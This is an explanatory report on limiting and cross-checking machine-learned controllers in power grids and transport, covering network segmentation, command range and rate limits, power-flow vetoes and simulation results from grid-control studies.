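# Isolating and cross-checking AI controllers in power grids and transport

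## How AI is used in grid and transport control, and what counts as a severe failure

Power grids and transport systems run largely on automatic control. Relays disconnect faulty power lines, governors hold generators at a steady speed, signalling equipment keeps trains apart, and traffic lights step through their phases. Most of this equipment follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and tested in advance. More recently, grid operators and transport companies have added machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data. An AI controller is a machine-learned system that recommends or issues control actions for physical equipment. It may suggest which line a grid operator should switch, or steer a car.

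A learned program can fail badly in a situation unlike its training data, and engineers usually cannot read its logic line by line as they can a relay's. Operators therefore guard against its failures in two ways. Isolation limits the networks and equipment the AI controller can reach and the range of commands it can issue. A runtime check is separate logic that accepts, changes or rejects each action the controller proposes while the system is operating. A rejection is called a veto.

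### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. A fault in OT can open a circuit breaker or prevent a brake from being applied, while a fault in office IT can lose data and time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, therefore uses "safety" to mean only physical safety. It includes the automated flow of vehicle traffic among the systems that can hurt people.

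Engineers commonly describe an OT installation with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels from the machinery at the bottom to the office at the top. The AI uses below come from CISA. The grid and transport examples are matched to levels only roughly, because real installations don't separate the levels cleanly.

| Level | What sits there | Examples | AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Current sensors, breakers, motors that move railway points | Source of training data |
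| 1 | Local controllers | Substation controllers, traffic-signal controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Substation control screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site or region | Control centres | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Planning, billing, office analysis | Language models and AI agents, often working on data exported from below |

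Data mostly travel up the stack and commands travel down. According to CISA, predictive models are the main type of AI used at levels 0 to 3, while large language models (the kind behind chatbots) are typically used at levels 4 and 5. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

How dangerous a controller's position is depends on how much it can affect as well as on its level. A bad command at level 1 takes effect with no operator in between, but it may black out only one street. An operator has to accept a bad recommendation at level 3 before it does any harm, but it can then affect a whole region.

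### How fast each kind of control has to act

When a power line short-circuits, a relay must detect the fault and a breaker must open, often within 50 to 100 milliseconds, before the fault damages equipment or pushes generators out of step. Engineers call this protection. Frequency control is slower. The grid's alternating current runs at 50 or 60 cycles a second, and that frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. Generators and batteries respond within seconds, and a central program sends them further corrections every few seconds. Dispatch, which sets how much each power station should produce, repeats about every five minutes in many markets. Maintenance planning works over days or months.

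Vehicles require some of the fastest control decisions. A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers three metres in a tenth of a second, so its software has to sense and decide many times a second. Train protection equipment also recalculates its speed limits in fractions of a second, though the train may need a kilometre or more to stop.

These intervals largely determine which protections are possible. A person has time to read and refuse a suggestion about tomorrow's maintenance, and perhaps one about the next five-minute dispatch, but not to approve a relay trip. CISA also warns that AI systems may miss the strict deadlines of operational technology (OT), which matters more the closer the system comes to active control.

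### Where AI is in use

AI was first used on the grid for forecasting and advice. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by Marot, Bessa and colleagues, reports a survey from late 2022 and early 2023 for CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. The 109 participants came from 26 countries, and 58 were system operators. The working group then chose five uses for closer study, based on their maturity and the sector's interest in them: forecasting renewable generation, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, sorting alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. All five fit into a control-room operator's ordinary work.

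ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes AI use at the operator that manages about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas. Its machine-learning tools forecast how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, from two hours ahead in five-minute steps out to a week ahead. The main forecast averages seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Another tool, which would find errors in market prices, was still in development in August 2025. ERCOT listed faster real-time optimization only as a potential use, along with advice from language models during emergencies, such as when to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. It blamed slow adoption partly on the difficulty of explaining what the models do.

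The use of AI in power grids has changed by 2026, but less than discussion of it suggests. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, still names maintenance priorities and demand forecasting as the main applications, and reports that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. In pv magazine's *KI im Stromnetz* (2026), a representative of a German grid company says it already uses AI to improve its forecasts of balancing energy, but the headline describes AI as a long way from replacing anything. In Hindustan Times' *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance*, Indian ministers say the government is exploring AI for the grid. The US Department of Energy is funding more ambitious tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

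AI that advises operators is most advanced at handling information. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, offers a tool that lets control-room staff ask about alarms in plain English and ranks the critical ones. California's grid operator has gone from a pilot to daily use of AI to check requests to take power lines and generators out of service. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described a prototype built on a language model, whose suggestions would be "advisory" and leave the final decision to operators. By 2026, a live system was reviewing more than 500 such requests a night in under eight minutes, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Human reviewers see the evidence and still make the final decision.

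Khuhro works for the vendor, and he reports figures for speed but not for how often the system misses a dangerous request. When asked about such misses, the panel he reports on gave sensible advice rather than a result, recommending comparison with classical methods and a human second line of defence. In this system, language models work closer to the control room than CISA's table suggests.

Grids still make limited use of closed-loop control, in which the AI's output takes effect without a person confirming it. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that operators are still cautious about fully autonomous optimization. It describes a runtime check in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based calculation verifies it. Its main field example of closed-loop control is Entergy Louisiana,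 a utility whose AI uses smart-meter data to predict which neighbourhood transformers are about to fail. The utility replaces some transformers early, and the system also reroutes power automatically.

In transport, machine learning is most advanced on the road. In the driverless taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, neural networks use camera, radar and laser readings to identify other road users and predict what they will do next, and the vehicle steers and brakes without a person confirming each move. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, but conventional automation drives them, and railways use machine learning mostly for inspection, maintenance and timetables. Machine learning is also used to recommend timings for traffic signals, while conventional controllers switch the lights. Findings about automated cars therefore usually concern AI, while findings about railway protection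 usually come from older systems.

Dependence on AI is growing even where it only advises. New York regulators audited utilities' use of AI and warned in September 2026 of new risks to critical infrastructure, Utility Dive reported.

### Safe states, and why a grid lacks a simple one

When a runtime check blocks an action, the system still has to do something else. The easiest option is to put the equipment in a safe state, a condition it can enter and stay in without harm.

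The safe state for a train is usually standing still, and railway engineers have designed around this for more than a century. In the classic air brake, pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so the brakes apply if the pipe bursts or a coupling parts. Loss of the controller can trigger the brakes in the same way. In most circumstances, a railway can therefore stop a train when in doubt and accept the delay. Stopping can still be dangerous if the train is on fire in a tunnel, and passengers who are stranded for hours may climb down onto the track.

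A power grid cannot be made safe by switching it off, because a total blackout is the accident the operator is trying to prevent. Generation has to match demand at every moment, and hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights depend on that balance. A blackout is also hard to reverse, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Crews must begin with the few stations that can start alone and rebuild the network piece by piece, often over many hours.

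Individual parts of a grid do have safe states. A relay protects a faulty line by disconnecting it, but the power it was carrying shifts at once to other lines and may overload them. If those disconnect too, the failure spreads. Even an intentional disconnection trades one harm for another. Stewart and colleagues describe wildfire systems in which an AI warning can trigger the shutdown of a power line. The shutdown removes a source of sparks but cuts power to the line's customers, whether or not the warning was correct.

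Grid operators guard against spreading failures with N-1 security, the rule that a grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 60, neither is overloaded, but the grid is not N-1 secure because losing one line would put about 120 megawatts on the other. If each were carrying 45, the remaining line would carry 90, which is within its limit. A runtime check that measured only present loadings would pass both cases.

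Systems that cannot safely stop when a fault occurs need to be fail-operational, which means able to keep working after the fault. This applies to a grid as a whole, and to an automated car in the middle lane of a motorway, at least until it reaches somewhere it can stop. One common approach is a backup controller, which is simpler and better verified than the AI controller and takes over when the AI controller is judged unsafe. CISA asks for something close to this, a mechanism that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation. Stewart and colleagues would match the safeguards to the stakes, so an AI that writes energy reports for customers could run with little supervision, while autonomous protection of the grid might need fallback and manual modes.

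A backup's usefulness depends on how independent it is of the AI controller. If a broken sensor feeds false readings to both, both may act wrongly at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two or more redundant channels fail from one shared cause.

### Frequency and severity

Failure severity is how much harm a failure does, and failure frequency is how often failures occur. Total harm depends on both, and a safeguard can reduce one without reducing the other. For example, it might prevent a hundred small outages but not a large one, or lower the speed of collisions without reducing their number.

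According to the American Public Power Association, NERC, the body that sets and enforces North American reliability standards, found in its 2026 review that grid reliability had measurably improved but the potential for serious events was growing. Robb (2026), testifying for NERC that March, also reported both strong operating metrics and the prevalence of actual and near emergencies. Both sources concern the North American grid as a whole, not AI.

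The usual measures of a power failure are how many customers lose power, how long they go without it, and how much energy the grid fails to deliver. Utilities also publish yearly averages. SAIFI is the average number of interruptions per customer, SAIDI is the average number of minutes without power per customer, and CAIDI, which is SAIDI divided by SAIFI, is the average length of an interruption.

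These averages can hide how severe individual outages are. For a utility with 100,000 customers, ten outages that each cut off 1,000 people for an hour give a SAIFI of 0.1 and a SAIDI of 6 minutes. One outage that cuts off 10,000 people for an hour gives the same figures. SAIDI alone also doesn't show whether a safeguard made outages rarer or shorter, because halving either their number or their length halves SAIDI. Only shortening them makes each outage less severe.

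Stewart and colleagues relay a claim that the system at Entergy Louisiana prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes. The first figure measures frequency. The second seems to measure severity, but if the minutes belong to the prevented outages, they average about 90 minutes per outage and don't show whether the remaining outages became shorter. The totals also don't separate early replacement of transformers, which is maintenance, from automatic rerouting, which is control.

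In transport, the measures are deaths, injuries and their severity, impact speed, and hours of delay. Impact speed is useful because a vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car that brakes from 60 to 30 kilometres an hour before a collision has lost three quarters of that energy. Delay is included because safeguards that reduce injuries can also cause delays. For example, a train that stops for a false alarm injures nobody but may hold up thousands of passengers.

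Researchers cannot test risky AI controllers on a live grid, so most of them use simulators and substitute measures. One measure is the number of time steps the AI keeps a simulated grid running before it collapses. A week divided into five-minute steps has 2,016 steps. Another is peak line loading, the highest flow on any line as a share of that line's limit. Both are easy to compute, but neither measures severity. A run usually ends when the simulated grid fails, so a collapse that would black out one town scores the same as one that would black out a country. Peak loading shows how close the grid came to its limits, but not how many people would have lost power if it had exceeded them.

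## Limiting what an AI controller can reach and command

Network isolation limits which machines an AI controller can exchange data with, and authority isolation limits what it can tell those machines to do. An operator needs both, because a controller with only one connection can still black out a district if it can use that connection to open any breaker in a substation. Even a controller that cannot issue commands may give an intruder a path to the breakers if it shares a network with them.

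Engineers developed most of these techniques to protect conventional control systems against equipment faults and hackers. The official guidance on using them with AI is recent and gives recommendations without measuring how much harm isolation prevents.

### Network isolation

The basic technique is segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them. A substation's protection relays might sit in one zone, its voltage controls in a second and the AI in a third, with firewalls between them that pass only listed kinds of message. If the AI then sends faulty commands, or an intruder takes it over, the direct damage should be limited to the few devices that accept its messages.

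In their December 2025 guidance, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies aim to stop AI systems from becoming a permanent route into the OT network. They recommend a push-based design, in which a computer inside the OT network sends the AI the data it needs and the AI has no standing connection for fetching it. The agencies also accept brokered access, in which an intermediate server passes on selected data or summaries. For data that must continue to a business network, they recommend one-way transfers and audited staging areas.

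A firewall can enforce one-way flow, but a mistake in its settings can let data flow back. A data diode enforces one-way flow in hardware. A typical one has a light source at the OT end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other end, so no software error can send a message back.

Strict one-way data flow out of the control zone suits forecasts and maintenance advice, but it rules out closed-loop control by an AI outside the zone, because the AI's commands can't get back in. An operator who wants closed-loop control must either run the AI inside the zone or open a return path. That path can be much narrower than the outgoing one. For example, thousands of sensor readings may leave every few minutes while a gateway lets in only one kind of message, such as a new voltage target for one transformer.

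The December guidance also calls for the AI to have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of ordinary users and machines. Without one, an investigator may not be able to tell whether an employee, a scheduled program or the AI sent the command to open a breaker. A separate identity also lets the operator cancel the AI's access without locking out the staff.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published in April 2026 with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State, applies zero trust to the networks that control physical equipment. Under zero trust, being inside a network does not by itself give a user or device access, and designers assume that an intruder has already broken in. The agencies advise against any direct trust between the login systems of the office and control networks, since an intruder who steals office passwords could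 otherwise use them on the equipment. Remote users should enter through a jump host, a hardened computer that serves as the only way in, and should have access only for as long as they need it. Each zone should also be able to keep its critical functions running without outside networks.

This guidance is about intruders, but much of it also applies to AI controllers. A vendor that updates its AI model remotely needs the kind of connection that a jump host controls. Just as the guidance assumes a breach has already happened, an engineer can assume the AI's outputs are already wrong and ask what the AI could do to the equipment.

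Old equipment limits these measures. According to CISA, most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, so many field devices carry out any correctly formed command, whoever sent it. A gateway in front of the device then has to check the sender's identity, and any message that bypasses the gateway goes unchecked. CISA also warns that segmentation is not foolproof. People bridge networks that are supposed to be physically separate, misconfigure virtual networks and write firewall rules that let too much through.

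### Authority isolation

The strictest limit on authority is a read-only role, in which the AI receives data but cannot change anything. CISA and its partners give the example of a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. It can only read operational technology (OT) data, a statistical test flags unusual predictions, and a timestamped log records every input and output. If the AI is wrong, a crew may service a healthy generator or neglect a failing one, but the AI cannot shut either down.

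An AI that does issue commands needs a list of the ones it may use. A voltage controller might have permission to change a transformer's target voltage but not to open breakers or alter relay settings, and the gateway would block any other command. Industrial controllers store each reading and setting as a separate data point, and in the April guidance CISA suggests setting read and write permissions for each one. The AI could then change the voltage target and read the measured voltage, but have no access to the setting that trips the equipment when the voltage gets too high. CISA also recommends separating control systems from safety systems, so that an intruder who takes over the first cannot disable the second.

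A range limit sets the highest and lowest values the AI may command, and a rate limit sets how fast the value may change. The best place for these limits is a conventional controller next to the equipment, where an error in the AI's software cannot alter them, provided the AI has no permission to rewrite them. The April guidance applies the same idea to monitoring, with engineers defining the range of valid behaviour and treating anything outside it as a warning.

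Operators also need a way to switch the AI off. Some vendors now build AI into OT devices, and CISA and its partners advise buyers to agree in advance on when those features can be disabled, and to keep that control themselves. They also recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI automation, such as when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety standard. An automatic threshold can trigger the switch without waiting for a person, which is useful because the agencies warn that problems with an AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice them. For the same reason, they recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. More elaborate switching logic, which hands over control according to the physical state of the equipment, is part of the design of backup controllers.

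Following the December guidance is voluntary, so any legal duty to isolate an AI controller has to come from standards and laws.

### A wrong command in a voltage controller

In an invented example, an AI adjusts the voltage on a power line that serves a few hundred homes. Engineers express voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, and every customer should receive between 0.95 and 1.05. Every five minutes the AI sends a target voltage to a transformer at the start of the line. A conventional device beside the transformer first checks each target, keeping it between 0.98 and 1.03 and limiting each change to 0.005.

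At noon the target is 1.00. Solar panels near the far end of the line are feeding in power, which raises the voltage there to 1.03. Then the sensor at the far end breaks and reports 0.90, and the AI responds by requesting a target of 1.10. The device deals with the request in four steps:

1. It confirms that the message carries the AI's identity and is a target-voltage command, the only kind the AI may send.
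2. It applies the range limit, which cuts 1.10 to 1.03.
3. It applies the rate limit. The present target is 1.00, so the new one can be no higher than 1.005.
4. It passes 1.005 to the transformer and logs both the request and the value it applied.

If *r* is the request and *u* is the present target, the device first computes *r′* = min(max(*r*, 0.98), 1.03). It then sets the new target to min(max(*r′*, *u* − 0.005), *u* + 0.005).

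With the device, the voltage at the far end rises only to 1.035 times its nominal value, instead of jumping to about 1.13 times, or 260 volts on a 230-volt supply. But the sensor is still broken, so the AI repeats its request every five minutes, and the device allows another small step each time.

| Time | AI's request | Target applied | Voltage at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before noon | none | 1.000 | 1.030 |
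| 12:00 | 1.10 | 1.005 | 1.035 |
| 12:05 | 1.10 | 1.010 | 1.040 |
| 12:10 | 1.10 | 1.015 | 1.045 |
| 12:15 | 1.10 | 1.020 | 1.050 |
| 12:20 | 1.10 | 1.025 | 1.055 |
| 12:25 | 1.10 | 1.030 | 1.060 |

The fifth command took the voltage at the far end over its limit, although every step obeyed both rules. The range limit was too loose because the engineers who set it assumed that solar panels would never add more than 0.02 to the voltage. The device did not prevent the failure, but it made it less severe. The voltage ended up 0.01 over the limit instead of 0.08, and operators had 20 minutes to notice before it exceeded the limit.

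The device could be improved by having it count how often it cuts a request. If it disconnected the AI at the third cut in a row, it would reject the 12:10 command and leave the far end at 1.040. This works only because the AI's requests in this example are large enough to be cut. An AI that requested 1.005, then 1.010, then 1.015 would produce the same rise in voltage without triggering a cut. A limit on total movement, such as 0.01 in any hour, would stop both, but it would also hold back an AI that was responding correctly to a sudden change in sunshine. A second voltage sensor at the far end would reveal the real problem, as long as it didn't share the first one's fault.

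Permitted steps can add up in other ways. An AI that moved the target up and down by 0.005 every five minutes would stay within both limits but make the transformer's switching gear operate 288 times a day, wearing it out. An AI that controls 1,000 batteries, each free to change its output by 10 kilowatts, can shift 10 megawatts at once. The total change across devices therefore needs its own limit.

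Limits that one company sets on its own AI controllers cannot control interactions between companies. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which the performance of the whole grid began to slip as researchers increased the number of grid operators using AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to their unexpected moves. A shorter list of allowed commands might make an operator's moves easier to anticipate, but this is conjecture.

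A learned controller that is working well may rarely need a clamp like the one in the example. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) reports that a controller on a simulated distribution grid broke its voltage limits in 0.05 percent of test cases, and the largest reported deviation was 0.004. If each case were a five-minute decision, that would be about one violation a week. The clamp is meant for larger and rarer errors, and tests under ordinary conditions reveal little about those.

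### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres are an early and well-described case of closed-loop AI with a local check. In 2016 the company built an AI system that recommended settings for its cooling equipment. Staff decided whether to apply them, and the energy used for cooling fell by around 40 percent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But applying the recommendations by hand took too much effort, so by 2018 Google was letting the AI control the cooling directly.

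*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system in which an AI in the cloud received a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the AI discarded any action in which it had low confidence. It then chose the settings that would use the least energy within safety constraints that the data-centre operators had defined. The local control system checked those settings against its own constraints before applying them.

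If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a sudden change in the equipment. Operators could also leave AI control at any time and return to the rules that had controlled the cooling before. Google limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have, accepting smaller savings in return. Savings still rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. That is less than the 40 percent reported for the advisory system, though the two figures may have different baselines.

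These figures come from Google itself and measure energy. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable, but they don't report how many commands the local check rejected or compare failures with and without it. The case therefore shows that a company can run this arrangement, but not how much it reduces the severity of failures. Both checks also relied on constraints that people had written in advance, so neither would have stopped a hazard that those constraints didn't cover.

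A data centre also tolerates control mistakes better than a grid does. Its temperature changes over minutes, and a cooling mistake affects one building. A grid's voltage responds to a command almost at once, and a failure can spread to neighbouring networks.

### Grid deployments in 2025 and 2026

Most uses of AI that grid companies have described since 2025 are advisory, and the main exception is Entergy Louisiana's automatic rerouting. In July 2025, a few hours after Typhoon Co-may reached Zhejiang province in eastern China, a human dispatcher at State Grid Jiaxing dealt with a tripping fault with help from an AI system called Qihang (China Daily, 2025). The company calls Qihang a virtual chief dispatcher, but it is a decision aid.

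Dispatch in China has mostly stayed that way because reliability comes first on the country's grid and current law doesn't assign responsibility for an AI's errors, according to an expert quoted by Dialogue Earth. More ambitious tools exist, but their published results don't make clear who or what issues the commands. The news site Seetao reports that Huairou National Laboratory and Southern Power Grid unveiled an AI model in December 2025 that can work out the state of a grid within 35 milliseconds. The site also mentions a successful demonstration in Yunnan, but estimating a grid's state is a different task from controlling it.

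In Germany, the utility Stadtwerk am See worked with several research institutes on prototype AI controllers that would reduce demand peaks on low-voltage lines and cut back generation if necessary. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* reports that the project used data from an industrial estate to simulate grid control.

Most research on learned grid controllers uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually on a simulated grid. *RL2Grid* (2025) is a set of test problems built with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany, and it includes safety constraints based on the operators' experience. The paper concludes that existing methods struggle with hard physical limits. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the differences between simulated test grids and real ones as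 a significant remaining challenge. Both findings are reasons to keep the limits on a controller's commands outside the learned program.

### What isolation costs

If the AI runs in the cloud, its connection to the control system can fail, so the local device needs a rule for what to do when that happens. The device can keep the last command for a while, but it should eventually return to ordinary automation, because a voltage target that works at noon may be wrong by evening. CISA and its partners warn that connecting cloud AI to control systems can also add security risks and delay. They advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on site or without a constant internet connection.

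Isolation adds delay. Suppose a staging server releases new data once a minute, the AI takes ten seconds to compute an answer and the gateway takes another second to check it. The command is then based on readings up to 71 seconds old. That delay is tolerable for a target that changes every five minutes, but far too long for frequency control. Heavy isolation therefore tends to confine an AI to slower tasks, unless the operator runs it inside the control zone and relies more on limiting what it can command.

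The AI may also lose data it needs. NS Energy reports that German operators often know little about the state of individual low-voltage lines and have to install more sensors before they can use AI there at all. Exporting only summaries leaves the AI with even less data. But more data does not always help. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, a learned controller with a limited set of measurements kept voltages within range about as well as the benchmark, a conventional optimizer with a full model of the network. Giving such a controller several times as many inputs can make it perform worse. An operator can therefore test how much data the AI needs before giving it access to more of the network.

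Disconnecting the AI can also cause failures. In the voltage example, an operator who switches off the AI at 12:30 finds the target at 1.030. If the device returned it to 1.000 in one jump, every customer's voltage would drop by 3 percent at once. If it applied the usual rate limit, which had also slowed the damage, the return would take six steps, and the far end would stay above its limit during the first step. Engineers could let the target fall faster, but that is safe only if no other customer on the line already has low voltage.

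A disconnect that affects many devices at once is more dangerous. If 1,000 batteries were each supplying 10 kilowatts when the cloud connection failed, and all of them stopped together, the grid would lose 10 megawatts. Staggering the shutdowns would make the loss more gradual, but each battery would need its own timer and a safe rule to follow while it waited.

In the December guidance, CISA and its partners say that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and they want operators to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and emergency procedures. In the April guidance, CISA warns that cutting off OT systems during a cyberattack can itself disrupt critical processes and cause safety incidents. It advises operators to decide beforehand which systems to disconnect, who may do it and how long the remaining functions can run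 alone. Emergency accounts should let staff in when normal access controls would keep them out.

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. An operator that counts on manual control as a fallback therefore has to keep its staff practising it while the AI is working.

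## Simulating a grid action before it is carried out

The limits in the voltage example stay the same all day, but whether a power line can be opened safely depends on what the rest of the grid is carrying at that moment. A fixed list of permitted commands would either forbid opening the line when it is harmless or allow it when it is dangerous. A runtime check can avoid this by calculating the action's effect on the grid before any switch moves.

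Engineers have long used such calculations to test switching plans written by people. Most of the evidence on using these calculations to check a learned controller comes from simulators.

### From proposal to decision

Most controllers in this research deal with congestion, which occurs when power lines are loaded near or beyond their limits. One cheap remedy is to change the grid's topology, the pattern of connections between its lines, generators and customers. An operator can disconnect a line, or split a substation by opening the switch between its two busbars, the metal bars to which lines and generators connect. Either action redirects power without changing the output of any power station.

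Nobody can set the flow on an ordinary line directly, because power divides among all the available routes. A power-flow calculation works out that division from the generation and demand at each point and the lines in service. The runtime check uses it in a loop:

1. The AI controller receives the latest readings and proposes an action, such as opening a line.
2. The check applies the action to a computer model of the grid and predicts the flow on every line.
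3. It divides each predicted flow by that line's limit, which gives the line's loading.
4. If the highest loading is 1 or less, the check passes the action on to the equipment.
5. If the highest loading is above 1, the check vetoes the action or replaces it with another.
6. New readings arrive and the loop starts again, usually after five minutes in the simulations.

The action passes if |*f*| / *F* is at most 1 on every line of the grid, where *f* is the line's predicted flow and *F* is its limit.

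The two main kinds of model for step 2 are the full AC calculation and the DC approximation. The AC calculation solves for voltages and losses as well as flows. Its equations are nonlinear, so the computer solves them by repeated approximation and sometimes finds no solution. The DC approximation is much faster. It assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value and that lines lose no power, which makes the flows proportional to generation and demand. The grid it describes still runs on alternating current. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, warn that a plan without overloads in the DC model may still have no workable AC solution, or may break voltage or stability limits.

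Both kinds of calculation describe the grid after it has settled, so they cannot show whether generators will fall out of step in the first seconds after a switch opens. This is one reason to have a backup controller for fast dynamics.

### Predicting the flow after a line opens

Under the DC approximation, the check can predict the effect of opening a line with one multiplication and one addition:

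new flow on line A = old flow on A + factor × flow on the opened line B

Engineers call the factor a line-outage distribution factor. It is the share of B's flow that moves to A.

Suppose line A has a limit of 100 megawatts (MW) and carries 75 MW. The AI controller proposes opening line B, which carries 60 MW, to relieve congestion elsewhere. The factor is 0.5, so the check predicts 75 + 0.5 × 60 = 105 MW on A. This is a loading of 1.05, which exceeds A's limit, so the check vetoes the action.

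The factor can be worked out from how an extra 100 MW sent from one end of B to the other would divide while B is still in service. If 60 MW travels along B, the other 40 MW takes other routes, including, say, 20 MW that passes over A. Once B is open, all 100 MW has to take the other routes, and A's share of those is 20/40, or 0.5. In general the factor is *a* / (1 − *b*), where *a* is the share of the transfer that passes over A and *b* is the share that passes over B, both measured before B opens. If B is the only connection between its two ends, *b* is 1 and the formula divides by zero, which correctly indicates that opening B would split the grid in two. The factor can also be negative, in which case opening B reduces the load on A and can cure an overload there.

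The check can give the wrong answer even when its arithmetic is correct, for example when a reading is out of date. If the reading for A is several minutes old and shows 68 MW instead of 75 MW, the check predicts 68 + 30 = 98 MW and accepts the action, but the real flow rises to 105 MW.

A safety margin helps, but it has to be as large as the possible error. If the reading for A may be 7 MW too low, the check can safely approve an action only when the predicted value is 93 MW or less. Errors in B's reading also affect the prediction, multiplied by the factor, so a possible error of 10 MW on B would lower the threshold by another 5 MW, to 88 MW. When the data is accurate, that threshold would also block many harmless actions.

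The factor itself can be out of date, because it changes when other lines open or close. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that had this problem in a competition. In the team's own tests, the controller recalculated the factors at every step, but on the competition's platform it took them from a copy of the grid that never changed, so it kept using the factors for the initial topology. The controller used them mainly to find promising actions, which it then tested with an AC simulation. A wrong factor could make it overlook a good action, but a bad action still had to pass the simulation.

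### Testing for the next failure

An action can pass the loading test without leaving the grid N-1 secure, so the check has to repeat the test for the loss of each remaining element and judge the action by the worst result. Suppose a different proposal would leave A at 85 MW, which passes. If lightning then disconnected line C, which carries 40 MW and also has a factor of 0.5, the flow on A would rise to 105 MW.

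One widely used test grid has 118 substations and 186 lines, and researchers often give controllers a choice of about 2,000 actions on it. Testing every action against the loss of every line would take more than 370,000 power-flow calculations for a single decision. Most designs therefore use a faster method, which can be a learned program, to shortlist the actions to test.

In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) describe a program that simulates grid actions before choosing one. They built it in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator used in the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which the French grid operator RTE started. They trained a neural network to imitate a slower program that simulates every action on a list and picks the one with the lowest peak loading. The network ranks the actions, and the basic agent simulates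 them in that order until it finds one that brings every line below 90 percent of its limit.

The N-1 variant takes the ten highest-ranked actions, simulates each with all lines in service and with single lines lost, and chooses the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If every action would lead to an overload after some failure, it ignores the N-1 results and chooses by loading with all lines in service, so N-1 security is a preference rather than a requirement. The test also omits the loss of one line, because earlier work had found that losing it always set off a cascade within three steps. An action could therefore pass and still leave the grid exposed to that failure.

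The extra screening made little difference. On 52 simulated weeks, each run with 20 random seeds, the average score rose from 43.84 to 44.43, where doing nothing scores 0 and completing every week scores 80. The median fell slightly, from 43.96 to 43.49. Hassouna and colleagues report significance tests against several other agents, but not against the same agent without N-1 screening. The agent with screening also picks the best of ten actions, while the basic agent takes the first adequate one, so this difference may explain even the small gain in the average.

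Part of the N-1 check can be done ahead of time. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) excluded any substation setting that could lead to an automatic blackout after the loss of a single line. On a 14-substation grid, this cut the number of available actions from 178 to 73. The filter needs no calculation during operation, but it is based only on how the grid is connected, so an action that passes it may still overload a line.

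### A runtime check under forced outages

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a learned grid controller with and without a runtime check. Malik used reinforcement learning to train a controller on the 14-substation grid in Grid2Op. The controller could disconnect any one line or do nothing. The check, which Malik calls a shield, simulated each proposed action one step ahead and rejected it if any line would exceed its limit.

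Malik then forced a line out of service and counted how many five-minute steps the grid survived, up to a limit of 200 (nearly 17 hours). One version also had a hierarchical policy, in which an upper layer sets a goal for the topology and a lower layer carries it out. The results are averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
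| Learned policy alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with check | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with check | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The check roughly tripled the survival time of the plain policy. The further increase from 158 to 200 with the hierarchical policy probably came mostly from better proposals, because the check intervened only once every four runs. But Malik doesn't report how the hierarchical policy fared in this test without the check, so the effects of the policy and the check can't be separated.

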